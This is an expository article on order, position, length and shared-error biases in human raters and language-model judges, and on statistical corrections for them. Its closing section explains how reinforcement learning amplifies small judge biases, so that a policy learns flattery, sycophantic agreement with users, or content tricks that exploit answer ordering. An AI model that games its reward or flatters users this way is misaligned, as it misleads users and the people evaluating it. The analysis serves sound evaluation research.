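*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) measured how one item affects the score of the next. In its machine translation data, at least 15 workers scored each batch of 100 translations, all in the same order. When a single worker did the scoring, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging over 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12.

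Workers can also be less likely to repeat an answer they have just given. When workers judged which of two events came first, the more accurate ones tended to alternate their answers. If such a worker has a 50% chance of giving an answer after its opposite, the chance is only 36% after the same answer. Mathur and colleagues attribute this to contrast between items or to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical outcomes is due to end.

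Their remedy is a separate random order for each worker, so that some workers see an item after a good one and others after a bad one. The previous item's effect on the average score then shrinks with the square root of the number of workers, to about a quarter for 15 workers, whereas with one shared order it stays the same size however many workers there are. Separate orders also increase disagreement between raters. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each annotator had their own order, and the paper suggests that this explains part of the difference between their scores.

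Giving each rater a separate task order doesn't remove a drift that all raters share. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) had 908 people label tweets in batches of 50. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive", perhaps because the raters grew tired. If every rater had a separate order, the drift would affect all tweets about equally, so comparisons between tweets would be fair. But the overall rate of tweets labeled hate speech would still be about 1.4 points lower than at the start of a batch. Screen layout had a larger effect. Across five ways of arranging the two questions, the estimated rate of hate speech at the start of a batch ranged from 27.7% to 35.0%, and reordering the tweets can't correct that.

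Speaking order can strongly affect human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges picked the correct side of a debate 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If both orders are used equally often, the first speaker wins 61% of debates and the judges are right in 52%, which is little better than guessing. In the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to a position term b of 0.45 and a true advantage for the correct side of only 0.08.

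Voters in the French arena Compar:IA showed almost no such effect. The first model won 49.94% of 137,293 decisive votes, and Zilinskas and colleagues could not distinguish this from an even split. But besides the association with formatting, voters more often chose answers with a varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in a 50-word stretch. Answers that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had 16.8% higher odds of winning. More votes would not average this preference out, because voters share it.

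### Swapping neighboring search results

Clicks on search results are another source of human judgments that is easy to collect, but they are strongly biased toward the top of the page. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, ran a search engine for the arXiv archive of academic papers. Users clicked the fifth result on about 5% of queries. When the engine moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, users clicked it more often than that.

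Their method, FairPairs, separates relevance from rank with small random swaps:

1. Choose at random whether to pair the results as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on, or as 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on.
2. Swap each pair with a probability of one half.
3. When a user clicks the lower result of a pair, count this as a vote for it over the result above.

The analyst compares documents i and j by the click rate each gets when it is just below the other. Both rates come from the lower position, so both documents have the same disadvantage. Clicks on the upper result don't count, because people read downward and may never have looked at the result below. No result moves more than one place, so the swaps barely affect the quality of the page.

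Radlinski and Joachims prove that the more relevant document gets the higher click rate under two assumptions. The first is that clicks depend on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are. The second is that the lower result gains more clicks when it becomes more relevant than when the upper result does.

They tested this on 44,399 queries with 48,976 clicks, moving the fiftieth result into one of the top eight places on the assumption that it was less relevant. As predicted, users clicked the lower result of a pair less often when it was the moved result, and the difference was significant for each of the first five pairs. A more relevant upper result slightly increased clicks on the lower one, apparently because a poor result makes some users give up. This effect was much smaller than the effect of the lower result's own relevance, so the second assumption held.

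An earlier laboratory study with Google results and expert ratings shows why the comparison is needed. When the second result was more relevant than the first, participants clicked the second in 13 of 56 cases and the first in 19, so a plain count favored the less relevant document. When the second result was less relevant, they clicked it in 4 of 64 cases. Comparing the second result's click rates in the two situations, 23% and 6%, correctly favors the more relevant document.

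FairPairs cannot correct for a misleadingly attractive summary. The summary moves with its document, as an answer's style does in an order swap.

### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, even though some are more accurate and some lean toward one label. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the raters' errors and the true labels together, originally for recorded answers from patients. Each rater has a confusion matrix, which *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) defines as a table of the rater's probabilities of giving label k′ when the true label is k. The key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that raters err independently once the true label is fixed.

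Suppose three raters label 2,000 answers, half of which are correct. Rater 1 is careful, while raters 2 and 3 accept half of the wrong answers.

| | Accepts a correct answer | Rejects a correct answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Rejects a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The analyst sees only the labels and has to recover these figures:

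1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the truth, the usual starting point according to *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016). Here it accepts 1,272 answers.
2. Estimate each confusion matrix by comparing the rater's labels with the current guess. Rater 1 seems to accept only 76% of correct answers, because the majority has let many wrong ones through. Raters 2 and 3 seem to accept only 32% of wrong answers.
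3. Use these matrices and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each answer in proportion to its probability, until the figures stop changing. Statisticians call this expectation-maximization, or EM.

On 306 answers, rater 1 says "wrong" and the other two say "correct". The majority vote accepts them all. After one round of the method, their probability of being correct is 78%, and it keeps falling in later rounds. If the labels fit the model exactly, the estimates settle at the figures in the table, which give

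weight for "correct" = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405

weight for "wrong" = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1125

These answers are therefore wrong with probability 0.1125/0.153, or 74%, so the method overrules the majority. Over all 2,000 answers, accuracy rises from 83.6% to 90.8%.

With L possible labels, each rater's matrix has L(L − 1) free entries, or 20 for a five-point scale. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that having this many entries often leads to overfitting on small datasets, and describes a simpler version with a single accuracy for each rater.

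### Exchanged labels and shared errors

The labels alone can't determine which group of answers is correct. If we call every correct answer in the example wrong and every wrong answer correct, rater 1 accepts 10% of "correct" answers and 90% of "wrong" ones, and the other two accept 50% and 90%. Every combination of labels has the same probability as before, so both readings fit equally well. With K labels there are K! such readings. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the reading in which most raters do better than chance, and a few answers with trusted labels can confirm that reading.

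Errors that most raters share cause a more serious problem. Suppose half of the answers are long, length is unrelated to correctness, and each of three raters accepts 90% of long answers and 10% of short ones. The method then fits the data perfectly by treating "long" as "correct". It estimates that all three raters are 90% accurate, although they are right only half the time. Adding raters with the same bias makes the estimated labels more certain but no more accurate.

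### Panels of language-model judges

Panels of language models have the same problem. If k judges have equal error rates and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their average error rate is only as precise as that of

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

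The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Reversing the order of the labels in the prompt left the panel at 2.15 effective judges, so label order does not explain the shared errors.

Kohli estimates that human panels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters. But Kohli simulates the human votes by drawing them from the same annotations that define the correct label, so an error most people share counts as correct.

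More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 across ten judges built from five small open-weight models, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On the same benchmark, their majority vote was still the most accurate in the comparison, at 93.3%.

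Shared errors also make weak evidence look strong. In one test with the ten judges, Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 answer pairs. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate quality from confounders, which are features that mislead several judges at once. CARE first estimates which judges' scores remain related after accounting for all the other judges. It then splits these relations into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many of them. The CARE-SVD version takes the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it. CARE-Tensor, designed for yes-or-no labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three roughly independent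 groups and infers quality and a confounder from how the groups' scores vary together.

The experiments used 11 to 20 small judges. On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD's average error was 6.5% to 26.8% lower than a majority vote's. The table shows accuracy on six other datasets.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
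| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on every dataset, by 3.3 to 21.4 points. CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three datasets, and Dawid-Skene lost 15 points on both PKU datasets. Dawid-Skene also had mixed results in Kohli, scoring 1.3 points below the majority vote on one dataset and 0.8 above it on another.

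CARE's gains depend on quality being the strongest signal that the judges share. If they all respond more strongly to length, CARE-SVD will treat length as quality, just as Dawid-Skene does in the example above. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor is quality when this is in doubt. Even when the method works, some bias remains. Adding a fake citation to answers changed CARE's combined scores by an average of 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.33 for a plain average of the judges.

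### When every rater sees the same suggestion

Showing raters a model's answer before they decide can introduce an error that they share. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers doing subjective tasks anchored on labels that a language model had suggested. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-generated labels for tables of emissions data. The accuracy of the first three suggestions had no effect on how they handled the next seven, but people with a favorable view of AI left more errors uncorrected.

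Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied raters who had time to check answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first stated their confidence in each option, then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received research guidelines written by the same model.

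GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the guidelines and 73% with them, so their research gave them no advantage over accepting the model's answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation.

The experiment did not pool the participants' verdicts, and pooling might not have helped. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, a majority of three raters will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of fifteen will accept it 79% of the time. Adding raters helps only on questions where fewer than half of them follow the model.

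A project can balance the model's suggestion by presenting a case for each option. Recchia and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model that was right 75% of the time. People who discussed the questions with the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, still no better than the model alone. Hiding the model's answer would remove the anchor, but people without specialist knowledge would have little else to go on for questions this difficult.

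## Biases that comparisons alone cannot reveal

When a single judge or a whole group of raters favors long answers, length can look like quality. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues showed that if every answer has its own quality score and a fixed style, no number of comparisons can separate a judge's preference for its style from a real difference in quality.

### Different qualities, identical verdicts

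The usual model for adjusting a judge's verdicts adds a style term, c · (x(first) − x(second)), and a position term b to the difference in quality scores s. Pick any number δ, add δ · x to every answer's quality and subtract δ from the bias coefficient c. The log-odds that the first answer wins are then:

s(first) + δ · x(first) − s(second) − δ · x(second) + (c − δ) · (x(first) − x(second)) + b

= s(first) − s(second) + c · (x(first) − x(second)) + b

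The δ terms cancel, so every predicted verdict stays the same. The verdicts can determine b and, apart from a constant shared by all answers, each answer's apparent quality, s + c · x, but not how much of that apparent quality is real.

Suppose A and C are terse (x = 0), B is elaborate (x = 1), and their apparent qualities are 1.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.3 for C.

| Assumed bias c | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Ranking |
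|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | A, C, B |

Each row predicts the same verdict for every pair, yet B is the best answer in one row and the worst in another.

The position term doesn't have this problem, because a closed loop of comparisons determines it. If b is 0.4, the log-odds that the first answer wins are −0.1 for A against B, 1.6 for B against C and −0.3 for C against A. They add up to 1.2, or 3b, in every row of the table, because the qualities and style bonuses cancel.

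Xu and colleagues checked the result on 48 pools of 16 to 80 answers, judged by four open-weight models. They varied c by up to 1 in each direction, refitted the quality scores each time, and measured how much worse the fit to the verdicts became. The loss was 0.0000 nats in every pool (a loss of one nat would make the observed verdicts about 2.7 times less likely). The largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but the extra data gave no information about c, which confirms that collecting more comparisons would not help. This follows from the algebra, so we learn nothing new about judges from the check.

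Psychometricians have long known about this problem, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A similar problem arises in a test without a trusted anchor item, where a bias on every item looks like a difference in ability. But people who adjust language-model judges often report c as if they had measured it.

### What a correction assumes

Software still returns a value for c because the fit includes a prior that favors small values. With a weak prior on c, the estimate is roughly the slope of apparent quality on the style feature. In the example, B's apparent quality is 0.85 above the average of A and C, so the estimated bias is about 0.85, and correcting for it moves B from first to second place. This correction amounts to assuming that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones.

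Xu and colleagues tested the correction on data built to satisfy this assumption. They made pools of 30 answers about the Moon, each with six statements, and made exactly five answers in each pool fully correct. They then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to about half of the answers, regardless of quality. Five cheap judges preferred the elaborate answers. Without correction, their top five included, on average, 61% of the fully correct answers. Running both orders and taking a majority vote also gave 61%, because swapping the order doesn't remove the preference for elaboration. The model with a bias term raised this to 85%, as did simply subtracting the average effect of length.

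Correcting an unbiased judge can make it less accurate. In one simulation, the correction lowered the share of best answers such a judge found from 86% to 79%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five best answers without correction, but Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on only three pools and Claude Opus 4.8 on only one.

On existing benchmarks, the effect of correcting for length and formatting depended on whether longer answers were actually better. In one adversarial subset of LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while the human labels favored it in 13%. The correction raised agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%. On ordinary LLMBar pairs, where the judge and the labels favored longer answers about equally often, agreement barely changed, from 94% to 93%. The correction used the human labels to learn the size of the bias, so these results don't show that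 comparisons alone would have been enough.

On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores. The correction, this time applied without labels, reduced the share of best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, the share of best answers found fell from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is weaker evidence of harm because GPT-4 produced the reference ranking and may itself be biased toward detail.

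In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and style rose, and eventually did harm. The harm began at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mostly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers. An evaluator therefore can't use a fixed threshold, and measuring the correlation would require knowing the quality of the answers.

Some statistical models avoid the mathematical problem by giving each system one score for all its answers. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted such a model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. Each system's answers vary in length while its score stays fixed, so the length coefficient is identifiable, as in length-controlled AlpacaEval. They estimated it at 0.16 and concluded that GPT-4 prefers longer answers "irrespective of content quality".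 That conclusion holds only if a system's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, and we cannot determine that from the verdicts.

They also report that GPT-4 gives models from its own family a bonus of 0.41. A model's family never changes, so GPT-4's pairwise verdicts alone cannot separate this bonus from the models' ability.

### Showing the same content at two lengths

In a paired rendering, the judge compares a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. The statistical model gives both versions the same quality score, so quality cancels, leaving the judge's bias toward the elaborate version, c, and toward whichever version comes first, b. If c is 0.8 and b is 0.4, the log-odds that the first version wins are 1.2 when the elaborate version comes first and −0.4 when the terse version does. Half the difference between these figures is c, and half their sum is b.

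Xu and colleagues fitted the same verdicts twice, first giving both versions of an answer separate scores and then a shared one. With separate scores, varying the bias c by up to 1 did not worsen the fit. With shared scores, it worsened the fit by 10.8 nats for 8 pairs of versions, 30.8 for 15, 75.3 for 25 and 172.7 for 40. Since the verdicts were identical, the information about c comes entirely from the assumption that both versions are equally good. If elaboration added 0.3 to real quality, the method would estimate the bias as 1.1 instead of 0.8 and penalize every elaborate answer too heavily.

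Comparing every pair of 30 answers in both orders takes 870 calls, and adding a second version of each answer raises this to 3,540. To measure only c, an evaluator can compare each answer with just its other version, which takes two calls per answer.

The assumption of equal quality was safe for the Moon answers because the added clauses contained no information. With ordinary answers, someone has to check that the rewrites are equally good. For *Inside the Unfair Judge*, six graduate students compared 500 answers with versions edited for length or sentiment, and each pair received three ratings. Correctness is easier to check in mathematics, so Fein and colleagues require only that length doesn't change the reward when correctness stays the same, rather than requiring a reward model to be neutral about length in general.

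Even a careful rewriter can change more than the intended feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this in *RATE* by rewriting each text twice. In one test, they asked GPT-4o to change whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the reward of one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest a 2-point effect, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero.

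The rewriting method assumes that a rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction and add to the reward independently of the feature. For length, the first assumption is doubtful, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. Measured this way, length had a much smaller effect on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from features that usually accompany length. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

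### Using trusted labels to switch correction on

An evaluator can also use the trusted-label gate to test whether a correction helps. The evaluator obtains reliable verdicts on a few pairs, from people or a stronger judge, and compares them with the corrected and uncorrected rankings. The evaluator applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does.

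Xu and colleagues tested the gate on five judges and 60 pools, drawing 100 random sets of labels per pool. The correction should be on when elaboration is irrelevant to quality and off when elaborate answers are better. The last column of the table gives the share of best answers found when elaboration is irrelevant.

| Trusted labels | Correctly switched on | Wrongly switched on, out of 6,000 trials | Best answers found |
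|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 70% |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 73% |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 76% |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 74% |

The gate rarely did harm, but it often failed to apply a useful correction. Always applying the correction would have found 85% of the best answers in these pools. No errors occurred with ten or more labels, but the true error rate could still be as high as 6% of pools.

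Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, compared with $0.014 for the cheap judge's comparisons on one pool. Reusing one decision for 100 pools brings the total to $0.0154 per pool, compared with $0.28 for a frontier judge. Xu and colleagues report success rates of 89% for the cheap judge and 93% for the frontier judge, but this comparison favors the cheap judge because its 89% relies on a correction that was always on and on the best number of comparisons, chosen in hindsight. With all the comparisons, the cheap judge succeeded 76% of the time.

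Reusing the decision assumes that elaboration relates to quality in the same way in every pool. The gate will leave the bias in place if the labels come from a stronger judge that is also biased toward elaboration, because the uncorrected ranking will then match the labels.

### Correcting errors without naming them

The gate tests a correction for one suspected feature. With a random sample of trusted labels, an evaluator can correct a judge's average error without knowing its cause. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyze the standard method, called prediction-powered inference:

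estimated score = judge's average on many unlabeled answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the labeled answers

If the judge passes 70% of a model's unlabeled answers, and it passes 69% of the labeled ones while experts pass 61%, subtracting the 8-point gap from 70% gives an estimate of 62%. The gap may come from length, flattery or an artifact nobody has thought of. The method corrects the model's average score but doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

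Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge with trusted labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would take 1,000 expert labels still needs at least 500. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when state-of-the-art judges evaluated much weaker models. Using a judge therefore reduces labeling least for new models that may be better than the judge, which is where developers most need help.

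Reusing one model's labels to correct the judge's scores for another can introduce a new error. Suppose a judge overrates one model by 8 points and another by 2. Subtracting 8 from both makes the second model look 6 points worse than it is. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that sharing a correction can reverse the apparent winner while giving the result high statistical confidence. The evaluator therefore needs labels for both models to check whether the judge makes the same errors on each.

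*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human preferences to correct individual verdicts. Its method, CaLLM, is based on multicalibration, which requires a judge's confidence to match the human preference rate within many groups of comparisons at once. For example, if the judge gives the first answer a 70% chance in pairs where that answer is much longer, people should prefer it in about 70% of those pairs. CaLLM searches for groups where confidence and human preference diverge, using the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of the difference between the answers' texts, so the evaluator doesn't have to define the groups.

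On five preference datasets, CaLLM reduced the judge's calibration error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best alternatives, which included length control and averaging over both orders, reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%. The comparison favors CaLLM because it was trained on human labels and the order-based methods were not, but CaLLM also beat simpler calibration methods that used the same kind of labels. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Giving CaLLM information about which answer was longer, which came first and which models belonged to the judge's family reduced the length error by another 32% on average.

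The paper also proves that some errors cannot be corrected using the representation. Suppose a judge always reports 50% confidence, and people prefer the first answer in 70% of one group of pairs and 30% of an equally large group. The judge is right on average but off by 20 points in each group. If the representation has no information that distinguishes the groups, no correction based on it can remove these errors. CaLLM also treats human preference as the truth, so any bias that people share with the judge looks correct.

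### Agreement without truth

Consistent verdicts can be unreliable labels, though evaluators sometimes trust them. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a judge compared 150 pairs of explanations, one tied to a structured record of evidence and the other not. It chose the explanation shown first in 83% of calls, and its verdict flipped on 66% of pairs when the order changed. On the remaining pairs, it strongly favored the explanations that were not tied to the evidence. The judge never saw the evidence, so its consistent verdicts reflected which explanation seemed more useful, and determining which was faithful required the record.

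Repeating the question doesn't help if the judge keeps making the same mistake. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts from each judge on LLMBar. For Qwen3 models, errors on repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes gave barely more information than one. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

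A judge's mistakes can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades two-option questions against its own answers, and every candidate model gets right everything that the judge gets right. The judge then marks a candidate down whenever the candidate solves a question that the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that the best candidate therefore gets the lowest score. This error does not depend on order or labels, so swapping them cannot reveal it.

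*JABER* (2026) allows for both explanations of agreement by jointly estimating the probability that a label is correct and the probability that the judges share a bias. It updates both estimates as new judgments arrive. Zhao and colleagues separate quality from shared biases statistically. When it is unclear which factor is quality, they suggest choosing the one that affects the judges most evenly. But a bias that affects every judge equally would also meet this test.

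Researchers are still finding artifacts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (November 2026) examines judges that see a few worked examples before they accept or reject an answer. When most of the examples ended in acceptance, the judge's acceptance rate rose 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one question-answering benchmark and 19.5 on another. When most ended in rejection, the rate stayed close to the consensus, although the experiment used only one such set of examples per benchmark. Averaging the results from the two kinds of prompt would leave about half of the inflation. Balancing the examples within each prompt is a better fix, but evaluators can only apply it if they already know about the problem.

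### Which artifacts can be removed

An artifact such as self-preference can have parts that need different remedies. In the study by Chae and colleagues, judges slightly underrated their own selections when author labels were removed, after adjustment for quality and each judge's strictness. But removing labels does not remove the part of self-preference that comes from repeated mistakes.

Sycophancy also depends partly on something the evaluator can control, the opinion that the user states in the prompt. On a factual question, the evaluator can reverse that opinion and average the verdicts from both versions, which cancels a constant bonus for agreement. This fails if an answer refers to the user's opinion, since the answer then makes sense in only one version.

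| Artifact | Does a known change cancel it? | Can adjustment handle it, and on what assumption? | Is outside truth needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Yes: swap or rotate the answers | Yes, if the effect is the same for every pair | Only if reading one answer changes how the judge reads the next |
| Label | Yes: exchange the labels | Yes, if the preference is the same for every question | No |
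| Length | Only if both versions are equally good | Yes, if length is unrelated to quality in these answers | Yes, to check either assumption |
| Formatting | Mostly: add or remove it and keep the words | Yes, if formatting doesn't help the reader | Yes, to find out whether it helps |
| Self-preference | Partly: remove author labels and rewrite the style | Partly, if other judges are fair on average | Yes, for mistakes the judge repeats |
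| Sycophancy | Partly: remove or reverse the user's opinion | Poorly, because agreement is sometimes correct | Yes, to know when the user is right |
| Shared factual error | No | Only if quality is the strongest signal the judges share | Yes |
| Artifacts nobody has listed | No, except by luck | Only with trusted labels, and if the error shows in the data used for correction | Yes: a random labeled sample shows their combined effect on the average |

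## Which leftover biases a policy learns to exploit

How far a favored style spreads in training depends largely on the size of the judge's bonus for it relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### How training multiplies a small bias

The usual training objective is

average reward − β · KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It is the average of log(policy probability / starting model probability) over the answers that the policy generates. The constant β sets how strongly drift is penalized.

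If a developer could set the probability of every answer freely, the best policy for a given prompt would be

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not change the objective. This requires reward − β · log(new/old) to be equal for all answers, which gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

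Suppose 5% of the starting model's answers open with flattery, and the judge gives these answers 0.1 extra reward. If β is 0.02, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.1/0.02) = e^5, or about 148. The odds go from 5:95 to 742:95, so about 89% of answers then open with flattery. The bias added 0.005 to the average reward in the audit, but adds 0.089 after training.

The table shows how the result depends on β and on the starting share, assuming the answers are equally good with and without the feature.

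| Share before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.15% | 18% |

A real improvement worth 0.1 would spread just as far, since only the reward matters. A feature can also spread while making answers worse. Suppose flattery lowers quality by 0.05, and the judge deducts this but still adds its bonus of 0.1. The net gain of 0.05 raises the share of flattering answers from 5% to 39% at β = 0.02.

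*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general rule for a feature that an answer either has or lacks. Training multiplies the odds of the feature by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's answers with the feature, and m₀ is the same average over those without it.

The exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards, so a feature can become more common even if its average reward is lower. Suppose answers without the feature get 0, while 99% of those with it get −0.1 and the other 1% get +0.2. At β = 0.1 the feature's share falls from 5% to 2%, but at β = 0.02 it rises to 92%. An evaluator who measured only the judge's average bias would expect the share to fall in both cases.

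Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then drew N responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model favored it and less common on the others. This selection doesn't train the model, but a version trained by reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than it had before that training.

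### Why position alone teaches the policy nothing

Suppose a judge's reward for an answer is q + b when the answer comes first and q − b when it comes second. The policy writes the answer before the software picks the order. With random order or an order swap, the expected reward is therefore

½(q + b) + ½(q − b) = q

The position effect cancels whatever the answer contains, so the policy has nothing to learn from it.

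Even a fixed order would be harmless if the policy's answers always came first, because the constant first-place bonus b would cancel when the probabilities are normalized. But a policy can exploit an order that depends on content. For example, if the software listed answers alphabetically, a policy could earn the bonus by starting its answers with a letter early in the alphabet.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, distinguishes random errors from errors that depend on a property of the answer. A policy can learn to trigger only the second kind. Randomizing the order of the answers makes position bias a random error for the policy, and random errors mostly slow learning. In one of the reviewed studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9%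 with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, however, so some policies tolerate much less noise.

Developers use both order swaps and random order. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training in which the judge compares each of n answers with every other one in both orders, and each reward averages 2(n − 1) comparisons. To reduce the number of comparisons, another version compares each answer with only one other, chosen at random. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomizes the order instead. It also shows that the order of the answers can greatly change a judge's accuracy, which for RRM-7B was 75.8% or 29.6% on the same instruction-following test.

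Position bias still weakens the training signal if the developer averages win probabilities instead of log-odds. For two nearly equal answers, the bias multiplies the difference in reward by about 1 − D², where D is the first answer's chance of winning minus the second's when the answers are equally good. *OSCAR* (2026) derives a factor of this form for how far a ranking model underestimates a judge's sensitivity to quality if it ignores position. Zhang and colleagues measured a position term of −4.7 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, which leaves only 4% of the difference, so a policy would learn very little about quality from that judge.

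### When the position effect depends on the answer

As with uneven carry-over, an order swap leaves some bias when the bonus for coming first differs from the penalty for coming second. Suppose answers that open with a confident summary gain 1.0 in log-odds when they come first but lose only 0.4 when they come second. Averaging the two orders leaves them a bonus of 0.3, which the policy can earn by writing more such openings. If the reward is the log-odds and β is 0.1, the share of answers with such openings rises from 5% to 51%.

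A rating scale with fixed ends can cause this kind of imbalance. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from −2 to +2 and warns that the effects of quality and position may not simply add near the ends. If an answer leads by 1.5 and the position effect is 1.0, it should score 2.5 when it comes first, but the scale caps it at 2. It scores 0.5 when it comes second, so its average is 1.25 instead of 1.5.

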